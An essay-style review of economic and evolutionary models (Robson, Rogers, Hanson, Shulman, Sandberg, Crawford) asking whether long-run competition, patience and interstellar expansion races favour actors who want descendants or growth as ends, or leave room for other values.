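Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, studies a gambling problem in which an individual repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. An individual whose utility function reflects the expected rate of producing offspring can adapt quickly to any set of payoffs by following a simple rule of thumb that requires no beliefs about probabilities. Robson also proves that any rule that does as well as possible for every set of payoffs must have the same utility function implicit in its choices.

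The converse is that all the best rules share one utility function, but this function only describes the choices a rule leads to. Someone who followed such a rule to please her mother would have the same function implicit in her choices. Robson's result is therefore compatible with Alchian's view that successful actors can have any number of motives, and it does not prove Hanson's prediction.

Status is another example of an intermediate goal. Robson thought it very plausible that concern with status has a biological origin, though he didn't think anyone had yet given a definitive account of it. In one model in his *Selected Abstracts*, richer males have more offspring, both directly and because wealth attracts mates. Competition for mates leads them to take gambles that could make them richer than other males, and everyone may end up worse off. If a similar desire to outdo others survived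 into an age of space travel, it could drive people who had no interest in having children to race each other for star systems.

### How well an actor must understand the world

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask more directly why people want anything except successful descendants. In their model, an agent decides whether to accept an option, such as a chance to eat. A success means, for example, surviving long enough to reproduce. If the agent accepts, it succeeds with probability p, and if it refuses, it succeeds with probability q. It doesn't know these probabilities exactly, so it relies on estimates, p̂ and q̂. Success is worth 1 to it, and the act of eating may have some additional worth, y. The agent eats if

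y + p̂ > q̂.

If y is zero, the agent eats only to succeed. If y is positive, it also enjoys food for its own sake. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the best value of y is zero if the agent is right, on average, when it thinks eating and refusing are equally good. If it tends to be wrong in those cases, a taste for food or an aversion to it can correct the mistake.

In one of their examples, the chance of success without eating is always 1/3, but the agent doesn't know this, and its estimate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It is therefore too optimistic about going hungry. The chance of success if it eats also varies evenly between 0 and 1, perhaps because food is sometimes dangerous to get, and the agent always knows this chance exactly. The best taste for food in this case is y = 1/3. The example implies the following chances of success, including those for an agent that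 knows the true risk of going hungry:

| | No taste for food | Taste for food (y = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know the risk of going hungry | 50% | 52.5% |
| Knows the risk of going hungry | 55.6% | 50% |

The taste for food helps the ignorant agent but harms the one that knows the risk. With y = 1/3, the knowledgeable agent always eats, even when getting the food is likely to kill it. Samuelson and Swinkels show that, in their model, any agent that fully understands how the world works does strictly better by wanting only to have as many descendants as possible than by also wanting food or sex for its own sake.

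They think animals have tastes because selection can change what an animal likes much more easily than what it knows. If some animals like carrots a little more than others do, selection can favour whichever group does better. Giving them an inborn knowledge of vitamin A and its health benefits would require a far more complicated brain. An animal also can't learn quickly enough from its own life that a famine may come next year if food has been plentiful for generations. Many of these obstacles would be smaller for a civilisation with libraries.

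Even then, experience may be a poor guide to some dangers. Samuelson and Swinkels ask why so many people fear snakes and so few fear mushrooms. Suppose that a snake kills one in a thousand people who walk through a swamp and the rest notice nothing, while a poisonous mushroom kills two in a thousand people who eat it and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is more dangerous, but someone who eats it will probably survive and learn to avoid it. Someone who wrongly thinks the swamp is safe may cross it every day until a snake bites him. An inborn fear of snakes that persists despite this belief could save his life.

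Far-future actors may face similar dangers. A new technology might work perfectly a thousand times and then destroy every world that uses it. After a thousand safe uses, an actor with a stubborn fear of such technologies might do better than one with only a desire for descendants and a confident estimate of the risk. Selection could then preserve some fears held for their own sake, even in actors who otherwise reasoned very well.

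In the model, wanting only descendants is best for an agent that understands the world well enough, which gives Hanson's argument a clear condition. But the model doesn't include agents like B. The utility of 1 that Samuelson and Swinkels assign to success may come from wanting descendants as an end, or from wanting cathedrals and knowing that only a lineage that survives can build them. Agents with either motive would eat on the same occasions. An agent that fully understands the world also knows how survival serves its other goals, so when understanding is good enough to make tastes unnecessary, the cathedral builder is at no disadvantage either.

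### Adopting a rival's strategy without its values

Some writers on artificial intelligence use the term "decoupling" for the possibility that an actor's ultimate values stop affecting how well it competes. At present they often do affect it. For example, people who value hard work tend to get ahead of people who value leisure. But with enough foresight and self-control, someone who loves leisure could work as hard as her rivals and rest once the competition is over.

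Foresight doesn't guarantee self-control. Samuelson and Swinkels note that people find it easy to leave cashews in the pantry and hard to resist them on the coffee table. Someone who is certain she won't eat them may still want them out of sight. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that this sensitivity to nearby food could have evolved because our ancestors were better at judging whether a hunt was worth the danger than whether they could safely refuse food in front of them. Feeling worse when they passed up nearby food was therefore useful.

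If B's colonists felt this way about happy towns, they would be tempted to stop building ships whenever they found a green valley. B might understand the plan perfectly and still fall behind. It could send machines that felt no such temptation, or keep its colonists away from green valleys until the end. Either might slow B down, but a member of A might be just as tempted to start copying itself.

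An actor may also be able to adopt a good strategy without fully understanding it. Alchian describes firms that copy the pricing, accounting and advertising of successful rivals without knowing which of these led to the success. B could likewise watch A's fleets and build similar ones. This requires much less foresight than working out the whole strategy, so Christiano's argument might apply to ordinary reasoners. But Alchian adds that success often depends on abandoning a rule at the right time. If fuel became scarce and A changed its ships, B might keep building the old ones for centuries before news of the change reached it.

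Even if actors could compete equally well whatever their values, some values might be more likely to arise than others. Somebody could perhaps design a skilled strategist that wanted only to count grains of sand, but few people would have a reason to. Alchian's distinction between how likely somebody is to try something and how well it works also applies to values. The values of the first capable planners could therefore matter a great deal, whether or not selection later favoured any of those values.

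Another objection to decoupling is that B can put off founding happy towns only if whoever holds its territory at the end still wants them. B may therefore have to check the values of every new generation of colonists and every new kind of mind, while an actor content with any powerful successor can spend less time on this. B will foresee this problem but may not be able to solve it. A has the same problem if it is particular about what counts as a copy, so the advantage belongs to actors that don't much mind what their successors are like.

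Christiano therefore has to assume that capable actors make very few mistakes when they work out from their goals what to do now, or that their rivals make just as many. The capable actors also need the self-control to carry out the plan. They don't have to be perfect if the competition is short, since small differences may not have time to add up. But they must exist before someone less thoughtful has taken everything.

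Hanson's assumption requires reasoning good enough that a plain desire for descendants works better than inherited tastes, but not so good that people with other goals can pursue descendants equally well as a means. If competition lasts for a very long time, even rare mistakes by people with other goals could be enough for selection to favour those who want descendants for their own sake. But if minds quickly improve to the point where such mistakes almost never happen, selection may have only a few generations to favour the people who want descendants most.

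## Whether selection favours patience, and what patient actors want

Actors who reason equally well can still differ in how much they care about what happens a thousand years from now. Christiano expects selection to act on this difference even where it acts on no other difference in values. If every long-term goal calls for expansion, only actors without long-term goals fall behind. He predicts that, if selection works efficiently, the people who care today about the year 3000 will have the most influence over it.

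His examples come from finance, family size and politics. Patient investors earn higher returns and eventually hold much of the wealth. People who care about the future may have more children to influence it, so later generations contain more people like them. In politics, some people use their influence to shape the government a hundred years from now, while others use theirs to win today.

The example from finance is the clearest. Suppose two funds each start with £1 million and earn 5% a year. The patient fund spends 1% of its wealth each year and grows by 4%, while the impatient one spends 3% and grows by 2%. After 200 years they own about £2.6 billion and £52 million, so the patient fund is larger by a factor of

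(1.04/1.02)^200 ≈ 49.

The impatient fund spends three times as much at first, but after about 57 years the patient fund spends more every year, even though it spends a smaller share of what it has. The ratio between the two funds hardly depends on the 5% return. If everyone's returns fell to 3%, the patient fund would still gain about 2% a year on the other. But it has to keep to its policy for 200 years without having its money confiscated.

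Christiano's other examples are weaker. People can have large families for reasons unrelated to the far future. A party that uses all its influence on the next century may lose the next election to a party that then rewrites the constitution. Unlike an investor, who keeps control of her money while she waits, a politician who waits lets somebody else govern.

### How patient evolution should have made us

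In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), the anthropologist Alan Rogers tried to work out how patient natural selection should have made people. He assumed that human preferences have reached an equilibrium, in which no mutation that changed how people weigh the present against the future could spread.

Imagine a mother who can eat some grain now or invest it for her daughter, who will receive the proceeds when she reaches the age her mother is now. A given amount of grain would help either of them equally at that age. But the daughter shares only half of her mother's genes, so a gene that leads the mother to invest will spread only if the investment more than doubles. If a generation lasts T years and the population grows at a rate g, she should be indifferent when the annual interest rate i satisfies

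e^(iT) = 2e^(gT), so i = (ln 2)/T + g.

The human population grew very slowly until the last few centuries, so Rogers sets g at zero. With a generation of 28.9 years, i comes to 2.4%. He describes the result as roughly 2% a year and thinks it agrees reasonably well with real long-term interest rates.

He also predicts that young adults will be less patient than their elders. A 20-year-old woman should value something that will help her survive at 40 only about half as much as the same help now. For delays of more than 50 years, people of all ages should discount at about the same rate, 2%.

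Rogers's model implies much less patience than Christiano has in mind. In the model, a benefit to a descendant loses half its value with each generation that separates her from the investor. A thousand years is about 35 generations, so a benefit to one descendant in the year 3000 would count for less than a twenty-billionth of the same benefit today.

In a comment published under the same title, Robson and Szentes (2008) support the general approach but argue that the 2% interest rate doesn't follow from it. A 20-year-old mother with a newborn daughter has to wait 20 years for the girl to reach the mother's current age, so she needs an investment that doubles in that time, which takes about 3.5% a year. A 30-year-old mother needs only 2.3%, so no single interest rate can leave both mothers indifferent. In Robson and Szentes's example, mothers save for their children in other ways and make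 no transfers of Rogers's kind.

They also object that his measure values all offspring alike, even though a child who inherits more is more likely to survive and have children of her own. In their example, mothers who followed his formula would save too little.

Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, go further and question whether sexual reproduction makes people impatient at all. A mother shares half her genes with a newborn this year and half with another born next year, so relatedness gives her no reason to prefer helping the earlier one. In their model, sex leads parents to shift resources from their children's survival to their own. Someone who is more likely to be alive next year has more reason to wait, so sex may well make people more patient.

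### Actors that copy themselves or live very long

Whatever the right account of human mothers, the ln 2 arises because a child is not a genetic copy of its parent. Rogers points out that the term disappears if parents and offspring are genetically identical. Hansson and Stuart assume this in their model, in which selected agents weigh all generations equally. Rogers considers the assumption unrealistic for humans, but it would hold for group A, whose members are copies.

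The remaining discount rate is the population growth rate plus the mortality rate, which Robson and colleagues call perhaps the most basic biological result. If an individual survives to next year with probability p, and the population multiplies by λ each year, a child born next year counts p/λ as much as one born now. With a 2% risk of death and 1% growth, this is 0.98/1.01, a discount of about 3%. Growth matters because a child born earlier can have children sooner. For software that doubles every week, a copy made next week is worth half as much as one made today, because today's copy will have become two by then.

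A group that cared only about how many copies existed in the year 10,000 would also follow this rule for as long as copies kept making more copies, even though the rule looks extremely impatient. A high discount rate can therefore reflect only fast growth, and not the dates an actor ultimately cares about, which are the subject of Christiano's claim.

Once growth stops, the discount rate depends only on mortality. An actor with a one in 10,000 chance of destruction each year would give something that happens in a thousand years about 90% of the weight of the same thing today. Christiano's prediction therefore fits durable actors that copy themselves much better than it fits human families. However, some dangers threaten all copies at once. Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, find that the discount rate is simply the sum of growth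 and mortality when each individual faces separate risks. If survival rates vary for the whole population together, as they might in a plague or a war between stars, selection favours a higher discount rate.

Hanson had discussed the same possibilities on a mailing list in *Re: Evolved Preferences* (1997), where he wrote that he thought the analysis was the same for asexual beings in general, for those that clone themselves or design their offspring, and for immortals. One reader was pleased that the models matched the patient, cautious immortals of science fiction. Hanson replied that the models also predict growth "as fast as possible", which those immortals lack.

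He also considered ideas that spread from person to person. If an idea has only a 10% chance of surviving in the future person who would benefit from a sacrifice today, it should make people even more impatient than a gene would, since a gene has a 50% chance of being in each child. Replacing one half with 10% in Rogers's formula gives ln 10 per generation, or about 8% a year. A foundation that expected only one in ten of its future directors to share its aims would have a similar reason to spend its money soon.

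### Patient investors in markets

Economists have studied which investors keep a share of an economy in the long run and which dwindle to nothing. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) prove that if an allocation is Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing, the outcome depends entirely on people's discount factors and beliefs. Markets produce such allocations when they are complete, which requires that people can trade claims on every possible event.

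This supports Christiano in two ways. Other things being equal, the more patient investor prevails, and what she wants to buy doesn't affect whether she does. Someone saving for cathedrals will do as well as someone saving for copies of herself if they are equally patient and their beliefs are equally accurate.

But patience can't make up for every mistake. Suppose our two funds also bet on a fair coin each year, at fair odds, and each divides all its wealth between heads and tails in proportion to how likely it thinks they are. The impatient fund puts half on each and always breaks even. The patient fund wrongly believes that heads has a 60% chance, so heads multiplies its wealth by 1.2 and tails by 0.8, and one of each leaves it with 96% of what it had. After 100 heads and 100 tails, it would be nearly a fifth smaller than the impatient fund, whereas without the bets it would be 49 times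 as large.

Smaller errors would leave the patient fund ahead. Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Impatience*, mention earlier work in which evolution favours patient people even over smart ones. Among equally patient investors, survival depends on accurate beliefs. Sandroni showed in 2000 that in complete markets survivors' beliefs must come to agree with the truth. Building on his work, Blume and Easley later showed that an investor could meet all the conditions he and they had found necessary for survival and still disappear.

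When markets are incomplete, Blume and Easley find that an investor's tastes other than patience can affect whether she survives. This is a serious limit for forecasts about space settlement. No insurance exists today against losing a galaxy to an invader, and a group that can't insure itself has to decide how many ships to keep at home for defence. A cautious group and a reckless one might then fare very differently, even if they are equally patient.

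### Why the patient are not in charge already

According to Hanson's *Long Views Are Coming*, patient actors don't already run the world, despite the advantage of patience, because planning far ahead is very hard. Predators and prey developed brains that plan only a small part of a chase. It took a lot of cultural selection to get farmers to plan for a year, saving grain for winter and seed for spring. Today's organisations manage modest plans over a few years, but fail badly at anything much longer.

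Hanson expects that if competition lasts long enough, it will produce actors that care about the distant future and can plan for it effectively, and that these actors will come to dominate. He calls the day this happens "Long View Day". He finds the prospect of pure reproducers disturbing, but thinks Long View Day would be wonderful because the future would no longer be neglected. He accepts that there might still be fights over its direction.

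On this account, caring about the year 3000 is little use to an actor that can't tell what will help. Hanson blames much of this difficulty on poor incentives. A failed five-year plan may wreck a manager's career, but if she makes a bad fifty-year plan, she can retire before anyone finds out. He would like to try prediction markets, in which people bet on what will happen, to hold planners to account. He doubts that longer lives would solve the problem, since even immortals can put the short run first. A low risk of death removes one reason for impatience, but an actor that has never faced selection might be impatient anyway.

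He also suggests freeing some investment organisations from human control, letting them reinvest everything, and selecting those whose assets grow best. He admits he is wary of creating powerful entities whose preferences differ from those of people alive at the time, but he fears the future will otherwise stay neglected.

His suggestion shows how selection for patience could produce something close to the Locusts. A fund that never spent anything would grow at the full 5% and after 200 years be about seven times larger than our patient fund. Its founders might have meant it to pay for hospitals one day. But if selection keeps favouring funds that put off spending, the largest may be those whose managers no longer want to spend the money on anything.

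### What patient people want now

Selection for patience can spread only long-term values that somebody already has, so Christiano's forecast depends on what people who care about the distant future want. He expects near-term interests to lose influence, leaving values that resemble the moral views people profess. He expects most of these views to be fairly compatible after reflection. If bargaining succeeds, he thinks the result might be ten times worse than what he would choose himself, but probably not a thousand times worse. A future governed by such values would be much more altruistic than the present.

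He concedes that his evidence comes mostly from academics and intellectuals. He also expects preferences about "what happens to me", at least on a narrow view of personal identity, to die out eventually. This is plausible if people live for 80 years, because a selfish person then has no use for wealth in the year 3000. But if Stalin had uploaded himself, he could have been selfish and still cared a great deal about the year 3000, since he would have expected to be there. Forethought likewise notes that values that don't discount the future may be self-interested or rest on a misguided ideology.

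Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, concentrates on misguided ideologies. He grants for the sake of argument that people who care about the distant future will gain influence, but observes that they include religious extremists, Nazis and Maoists, who also have a vision of how the world should be. To see what might happen to a more altruistic group, he uses the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory,

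dx/dt = x(f − f̄),

where x is a group's share of the population, f is the rate at which it spreads, and f̄ is the average rate for everyone. A group's share rises only while it spreads faster than average.

In his example, altruists who care about the long term start with 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5. Fanatics start with 0.2% and spread at 1.8, while everyone else spreads at 1. The altruists' share grows at first because nearly everyone else spreads more slowly. It peaks at just over 20%, then falls as the growing share of fanatics pushes the average rate above 1.5. If we run his numbers for 20 units of time, the altruists are back to about 1.2% and the fanatics make up nearly all the rest.

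Crawford finds it implausible that any fanatical group would keep such a lead forever, and equally implausible that altruists would always spread faster than every such group. In an example he gives that favours the altruists, they start with 5% of the population and always spread at a rate of 1.5. The rest of the population belongs to fanatical groups that take turns spreading at 2 and otherwise spread at 0.8. Some fanatical group is always growing faster than the altruists, yet the altruists come to outnumber the fanatics, because each fanatical group falls further behind them in its bad years than it catches up in its good ones.

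History seems to offer some support for the second example. Crawford cites Nazism as an ideology that spread quickly in a time of fear and uncertainty, but the Nazis held power for only twelve years. Medieval Christian fundamentalism, another of his examples, lasted much longer. He thinks fanatics recruit well in a crisis because they offer a simple message and a strong sense of belonging. They are also more willing to seize power ruthlessly and to break rules that others respect, as group A might when it takes systems that C leaves alone. But altruists may reason better and find it easier to cooperate. Crawford concludes that we have no principled way to assign precise probabilities to who will win.

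Crawford has a separate reason to doubt that patient people will have the most influence, even if there are no fanatics. Altruists who care about the distant future know that a drastic step could do enormous harm and that they might change their minds about what is good, so they may hesitate while someone with short-term aims acts. He suggests that Donald Trump is probably best described as caring about the short term, but that his decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement could have had large long-term effects.

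Hesitation would do the most harm where the first mover can settle a matter permanently. It would do less harm in a slow competition, because a patient fund keeps growing while its managers can't decide what to buy.

### How many of the patient are altruists

According to Forethought, few people today want to use as many galaxies as possible for anything, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. But many more people may come to want this, some for selfish reasons, as they become vastly richer and have advanced AI to help them reflect. Forethought roughly guesses that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with such wants as among people in general. If one person in a hundred were an altruist in the relevant sense, about a tenth of those competing for the galaxies would be altruists. These altruists would also disagree with one another about what is good.

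How rich people use their money today is weak evidence of what they ultimately want. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a real return of 5%, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Forethought takes this as a sign that greater wealth may not make people much more altruistic. It could also be a sign of patience, since someone who planned to give away a much larger fortune in a hundred years would give little now, and would look the same from outside as someone who never meant to give it away.

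Patient people may also run out of time. Our patient fund needed about 36 years to become twice as large as its rival, and if whoever is in power before then makes irreversible decisions, the other 164 years of growth won't matter. Forethought mentions trade as a quicker route. A star system received in 200 years is worth about 1/370 of one today to someone who discounts the future at 3% a year, and about 1/7 to someone who discounts it at 1%. Both would gain if the impatient person sold her claim on the future system to the patient one for, say, 1/50 of a system now.

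If people could rely on such contracts, those who are patient might very quickly buy most of the distant future's resources, long before selection had made patient people numerous or rich. The buyers would be whoever was patient at the time of the sale. If most of these buyers wanted copies of themselves, group A would own those resources before space settlement began.

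## What other aims cost during expansion, and what happens when it ends

If nobody can buy the distant future in advance, actors will have to claim it by getting there first. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models what a long race of this kind would do to the people in it. Space in the model is nearly empty except for "oases" such as stars. A seed, a ship able to found a colony, lands at an oasis and grows into a colony that launches its own seeds. Whoever lands first keeps the oasis, since nobody can enforce property rights over places no one has reached. Colonists want different things, and the race lasts long enough for the fastest to take over the frontier.

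The number of surviving seeds that each colony sends on to the next region is

G = R / (C × A),

where R is what the colony can spend on launches, C is what one seed costs, and A is the number of seeds it has to launch for one to survive the journey. Hanson shows that at the front, G settles at 1. Suppose a colony can afford 1,000 seeds and one in 100 survives, so that ten seeds reach new oases. The colony could launch earlier or send its seeds faster, lose more of them, and still replace itself. Colonists who did this would pull ahead of the rest, and the pressure to go faster would stop only when an average of one seed from each colony survived.

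At that point a colony can't use any resources for other aims without losing speed. If it gives 1% of them to gardens, it launches 990 seeds and falls just short of replacing itself, unless it grows a little longer first. Hanson concludes that colonists at the front will care mainly about whatever keeps them there, and that those who fall behind will use what they have left to catch up. He compares the race to a wildfire that turns the kindling to ash but hardly touches the slow-burning trunks.

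How much the gardens matter depends on numbers that the model leaves open. If the colony's resources double every year, it makes up the 1% in about five days. Over 1,000 voyages of a century each, the gardeners would fall about 15 years behind. They would lose only the stars they would otherwise have reached less than 15 years before their rivals.

### Settling first and building later

In 2012, Shulman argued that other aims could slow an actor down far less than this. His Eudaimonians want to fill the stars with good lives, but they don't need any along the way. They can travel at nearly the maximum speed until they reach the most distant galaxies within range, and only then start creating those lives. The only extra thing their ships have to carry is the instruction to do so.

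Shulman gave some illustrative figures. A probe that builds factories, makes fuel and launches more probes would need an AI system and perhaps many exabytes of technical and astronomical information. The instruction to create good lives might add one part in a billion to this. A billionth of an exabyte is a gigabyte, enough for about a thousand long books. An instruction to obey later orders could be even shorter. Since the engines, shielding and machinery might weigh far more than the data store, he supposed that the instruction would slow the probe by about one part in a trillion. While the Locusts travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would travel 9,999,999,999.99, so at close to the speed of light they would arrive about four days later.

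These figures are assumptions, since nobody has designed such a probe and Shulman says only that the penalty might be this small. If it were a thousand times larger, the Eudaimonians would still arrive only ten years late, but if it were a million times larger, they would arrive 10,000 years late and might lose many of the galaxies that both groups had aimed for.

Even a four-day delay would lose a star if two otherwise identical ships were racing for it. But Shulman argues that meteorite impacts, exploding stars and the uneven spacing of stars would affect arrival times far more. If arrival times vary by years, the delayed ship would still win almost half the time.

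The argument depends on a distinction Carlsmith draws in his talk on whether goodness can compete. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard does the work, the parents' values direct it, and it is done for the children. The guard doesn't need to be lovable. Similarly, a Eudaimonian ship doesn't need happy passengers and can be as bare and efficient as a Locust ship.

Hanson commented under Shulman's post that the plan would work for actors who could first compete as hard as everyone else and then stop, but that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. The reply was that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. The next section discusses whether that programming would survive billions of years of copying.

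Shulman also gave a reason to expect few Locusts at the start. The first launches would take enormous effort, and hardly anyone would be excited to pay for ships that only make more ships. A project that promised scientific discoveries, protection from aliens or new worlds full of happy people would find backers more easily. This may affect who leaves first, but some of the travellers could still become more like Locusts later.

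### Why it matters how far anyone can go

If unclaimed stars went on forever in every direction, even a penalty of one part in a trillion would eventually decide the race. After a trillion trillion light-years, the Locusts would be a trillion light-years ahead. They would have surrounded the Eudaimonians long before that, and would own nearly everything outside the enclosed region.

No race can be that long in our universe, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, puts the limit at about 4.7 billion parsecs (15 billion light-years) for something travelling at the speed of light. Slower probes can't get as far. Over the full distance, Shulman's penalty comes to less than a week.

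The number of stops matters as well as the distance, because selection acts over generations. Hanson's seeds make short hops, so the race to the edge of a galaxy might take thousands of generations. Sandberg had earlier helped outline a plan in which a civilisation uses a small part of one solar system to send probes to every reachable galaxy, and the probes then spread to the stars inside each one. There would be very few rounds of selection between galaxies, though there might be more within them. Sandberg finds that slower probes can travel farther if they stop to speed up again. At half the speed of light, a stop every billion years extends their reach by 86%, but stops that rare would still allow little selection.

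Hanson and Sandberg therefore disagree about an engineering question that affects the whole argument. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson 2008) assumes that no seed can reliably cross a million light-years in a single voyage. If this is right, small differences between groups have many chances to add up. But if ships can cross between galaxies without stopping, most of the contest will be over before selection has changed anyone much.

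A delay before launch also matters less on a longer voyage. According to Sandberg's formula, someone sending a probe a billion light-years should be willing to wait a year to make it faster by one part in a billion. Group C, which wants a fair procedure before anyone settles, might have to wait a thousand years for a reply from distant neighbours. To make up that time over a billion light-years, at 99% of the speed of light, it would need to put about 0.006% more energy into each probe, which it could get by launching 0.006% fewer probes. But no ship could make up a thousand years on a trip of ten light-years, so C would lose the nearby stars.

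Those losses could hurt C in the longer race. Sandberg finds that an effective strategy is to take nearby resources first and use them to launch fast probes farther away. He also shows that when each side can see the other's plans, the side with more resources can send a slightly faster probe to every target and arrive first everywhere. The other side can concentrate on a few targets, but its rival can do the same if it finds out. A small delay near home could therefore matter more than any number of extra instructions on board, unless both sides already fly at the speed above which dust and radiation make flight too dangerous.

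### Aims that cannot wait

The Eudaimonians do well because they can expand first and create good lives later. The forum essay on "grabby" values accepts that actors with many different goals could do the same, but argues that some values make this harder than others. For example, people who would hate to pollute space have a reason to hold back from the first launch. A follow-up argues that concern about suffering is especially likely to slow a group down.

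He compares two groups that both value pleasure. The first also wants to prevent suffering, while the second doesn't mind it. Suppose careless expansion would create 100 units of pleasure and 10 of suffering, and that a unit of one cancels a unit of the other. The first group should still expand, because the total is positive. But if it could halve the suffering by giving up three units of pleasure, it would do so, since 97 minus 5 is more than 100 minus 10. It would then have grown 3% less than the second group, which would have no reason to make that trade.

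The careful group can't postpone all its precautions until expansion ends, because some of the suffering would happen on the way. Ships might run simulations containing minds in pain, or fight wars with others they meet. If their values become slightly corrupted, they might build something close to what the group wanted but full of misery. The essayist adds that people who worry most about suffering today often doubt whether anyone should settle space at all. They could join the careless group and argue for caution from inside, but he expects the group to push out members who slow it down.

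He thinks it is almost obvious that the effect is real, but he is deeply unsure how large it is. A commenter on his earlier essay observed that if even a half-hearted civilisation can build ships that travel at nearly the speed of light, a more eager one won't be much faster. Shulman's post led to a discussion of suffering in the probes, in which he pointed out that a probe would consist mostly of fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for computation. Even if its control system suffered, the good lives that the Eudaimonians created afterwards could outweigh this many times over.

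That answer should satisfy group B, which cares about the total, but not someone who refuses to create a suffering mind whatever the benefit. So selection may well work against people with strict scruples about suffering. But this gives Hanson's prediction little support. The careless group wants pleasure, though it could just as well have wanted cathedrals, and it gets ahead because it objects to one fewer thing. It need not want descendants as an end.

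Carlsmith lists more ways in which good values might be at a disadvantage. People with good values may need to protect fragile human bodies that a rival doesn't have. They may stop to ask whether they are making a terrible mistake, while less reflective rivals press on. They may also refuse to use tyranny or exploitation, even where these work best. Carlsmith notes that liberal societies have competed well for about a century, which is a short test given the variety of political strategies that might exist.

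Some of these disadvantages come from being good and others from caring about anything beyond growth. Group A might use tyranny without hesitation, but it has to protect its copies, as humans have to protect their bodies, and make sure that later generations still count as copies. Only an actor with no aim beyond growth avoids all of these disadvantages, and it is hard to say how much that would help. Carlsmith doubts that competitors can even be ranked in a single order of strength, since a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land.

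### Racing against Locusts

A and B could both gain by agreeing not to burn star systems as fuel in a race with each other, and Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that advanced actors could make such agreements. Locusts want to use resources up and move on, so the prospect of saving those systems would give them no reason to slow down.

Shulman expects the Eudaimonians to burn systems too, as long as this leads to more good lives in the end. Suppose that early in the race, burning one system for speed wins three others. Both B and the Locusts will burn it. Later, when most reachable stars have owners, burning a system might win only half of another one on average. B will then stop, because it would lose more than it gained, but the Locusts will carry on. When no unclaimed stars are left, burning a system for speed wins nothing.

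In the middle stage, the Locusts take some stars that B would otherwise have reached. But they burn two systems for each one they gain, so they end up with a lot of territory and few resources left in it. If a power-holder is an actor who controls a large share of resources, the Locusts may have spread the farthest without holding the most power. An actor like the collector of galaxies, who wants to own systems rather than pass through them, wouldn't burn two to gain one. Wanting expansion as an end can therefore mean wanting to spread or wanting to own what one reaches, and only the second leaves the actor with much at the end.

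This is less reassuring if the Locusts can take what other people have saved. One reader of Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence is easier than attack in space at about 80%, because attackers must send weapons across enormous distances, while whoever reaches a system first can protect it with a small part of its resources. He concluded that unrestrained competition with Locusts would lose only about 20% of the future's value in expectation, which treats nearly everything as lost if attack is easier and nearly nothing if it isn't. Hanson makes a similar assumption in his 2008 chapter. He thinks long-range weapons might destroy a colony with little effort, but that an attacker who wanted the colony's resources would have to use up more on the invasion than it gained.

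Sandberg adds that a defender could destroy its own resources instead of letting an invader have them. The invader would then have spent resources on the journey and gained nothing. He recognises that this deters only invaders who come for the defender's resources. It wouldn't deter group D, which thinks the universe would be better with fewer minds in it and so would welcome the destruction. B might also find it hard to make the threat believable, since carrying it out would mean destroying its own happy towns.

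The 80% is an intuition, and Carlsmith is surprised by how much confidence people express on this subject. The reader himself raised a serious difficulty. The most efficient structures may be too large to dodge an incoming weapon, in which case B would have to choose between using its resources well and keeping them safe. He also thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that someone could trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would destroy everything in its path. Defences that protect one planet from another would not stop it.

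If attack turns out to be easier than defence, B needs a large arsenal for as long as Locusts exist, and it can't negotiate mutual disarmament with neighbours who enjoy building weapons. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require someone to prevent Locust-like actors from arising or growing powerful. He finds this frightening too, because an authority strong enough to do it could also stop people from exploring, learning or having children.

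### Behind the front

Most of the settled universe will eventually lie far behind the front, so the values of the colonists at the front may matter less than the values of those who stay behind. Wei Dai suggested on a mailing list in 1998 that the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between regions and barely affect their interiors. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay that way for very long.

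Ten years later, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, he gave the interior more attention. A group can stay competitive at the front for a long time while occasionally leaving a few people behind with some equipment. These people can develop their oasis, settle deserted ones nearby and defend the area against latecomers. Hanson thinks competition at the front selects only weakly against leaving settlers behind. The character of the interior would therefore depend on which groups happened to leave them, for reasons hard to predict.

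Suppose that B and the Locusts each make up half of the front. B leaves settlers at one stop in ten, and the Locusts do so at one in a hundred. B's settlers then start with ten times as many oases, and if both kinds fill the gaps around them equally fast, B ends up with about 91% of the interior. B may lose some ground at the front by leaving more settlers, but as the calculation about gardens showed, this could be very little. The Locusts will also have taken the resources that are quickest to use, and those that remain may suit people who are in no hurry.

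Hanson's earlier paper allows for a second wave of settlers who travel more slowly and use what the first wave left. The volume a wave covers is proportional to the cube of its speed, so a second wave moving at 79% of the first wave's speed covers about half as much volume in the same time, and one moving at 90% covers nearly three-quarters as much. Hanson says these slower colonists, whose preferences might be very different, are perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis.

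He is only modestly confident in this picture, estimating at least a 5% chance that the assumptions of his 2008 chapter would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. He also leaves open which kinds of settler would eventually do best in the interior, so even if the chapter is right, we learn little from it about who will hold most of the resources long after the front has passed.

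### After the last unclaimed star

Once no unclaimed stars are left, A can start copying itself and B can found its happy towns. The collector continues to own things. If the Locusts have nowhere left to go, they can attack somebody or give up expanding.

Forethought gives the example of Alice, who wants to own as many books as possible, and Bob, who wants books only because they help him to be well-read. Alice will probably own far more, including many that she never opens. Forethought argues from this that people who want useful things such as knowledge only as a means will produce less of them than people who want them as an end, even if those things are also good in themselves.

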